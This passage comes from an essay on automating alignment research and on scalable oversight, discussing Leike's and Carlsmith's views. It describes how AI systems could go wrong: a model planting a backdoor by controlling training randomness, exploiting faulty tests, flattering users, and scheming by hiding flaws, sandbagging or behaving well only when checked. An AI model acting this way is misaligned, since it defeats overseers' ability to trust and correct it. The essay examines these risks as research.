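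0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%

of them. The reviewers were clearly picking up something, but agreement well above chance still doesn't show that they were right.

Leike said what would change his mind. If reviewers agreed no more often than chance, he would count it as evidence that alignment research is hard to automate. He also saw the gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it states as a measure of what the model's output leaves out. Saunders and colleagues had found a smaller gap than he expected, and his team had since struggled to produce a clear example of one, even with code written for the purpose. But the gap didn't shrink in larger models, which worried him.

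He granted that his principle may fail when someone is trying to deceive the checker. A malicious model could put a back door into another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. Reviewers might also have to judge a program without running it, in case it was dangerous. Then it could be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find what was hidden in it.

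Leike, by then at Anthropic, said in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever. Simple training had greatly improved models' behaviour during 2025, and he thought a human-level automated alignment researcher was in sight. But he still described the work as "easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it remained unsolved.

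The essay also reports that Leike's colleagues spent much of 2025 studying oversight of hard, fuzzy tasks, which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. They didn't know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so their methods had nothing to improve. If so, the lack of progress reflects the limits of the available tests more than those of amplification. Researchers would still have the least evidence on the tasks most like real oversight.

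Leike thought that automated research could get around this, because progress in many areas is measurable. He counted scalable oversight, the general name for methods like amplification, among those areas because researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) instead uses scalable oversight as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise. Both descriptions are reasonable, because this measure is easy to calculate on competition mathematics but impossible to calculate on tasks where nobody knows the right answers. An automated researcher could therefore make rapid progress on the measure without anyone knowing how much of it would carry over to those tasks.

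For research that depends on judgment, Leike suggested having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. A reader replied that human science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, while closely related models may repeat the same one. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which gives this objection some support. Repeating an experiment can catch an accidental error, but even many repetitions could fail to reveal a misjudgment about what the experiment means.

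### Poor evaluation and deliberate sabotage

In 2025, Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of failure, which explains why people read the same experiments so differently. In the first, people evaluate the work badly even though the model isn't working against anyone. The model may exploit a faulty test or flatter the user, or people may not know how to judge its output. In the second, which Carlsmith calls *scheming*, the model undermines the work on purpose because it wants power and expects to gain from the failure. Such a model might hide a flaw in its research or pretend to be less capable than it is.

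He was fairly hopeful about the first kind of failure. That failure also makes models worse at coding, business and medicine, so developers have commercial reasons to fix it. He also thought that, at first, overseers only need to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating something far beyond them. But he left open how much methods like debate and splitting up tasks can help. A huge team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, however finely they divided the task and however many debates they heard. Physicists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman work.

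Most of the table is evidence about this first kind of failure. If a model isn't scheming, an overseer can reasonably expect it to be roughly as accurate on questions without known answers as it is on similar questions with them. The overseer can also use what Carlsmith calls *process-focused* evaluation, which considers how the model was made and how it behaves elsewhere, as well as the work itself.

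This inference fails if the model is scheming, because a scheming model can behave well wherever it expects people to check, and its record then shows only that it can tell when they are checking. Unless researchers can detect scheming by other means, the overseer has to catch the sabotage in the work itself. Carlsmith saw this as another reason to be more optimistic about experimental research than about conceptual research, because people can rerun the experiments. He thought in 2025 that existing models were very unlikely to be scheming, and that the first models able to automate alignment research might not be either.

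Measuring an overseer's average accuracy is a fair test for the first kind of failure. Testing for the second kind would require a model that tries as hard as it can to get bad work past an assisted overseer, chooses when to try, and keeps this aim through training. The models in Engels and colleagues' contests did not meet all these conditions, and neither did the models that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told to mislead.
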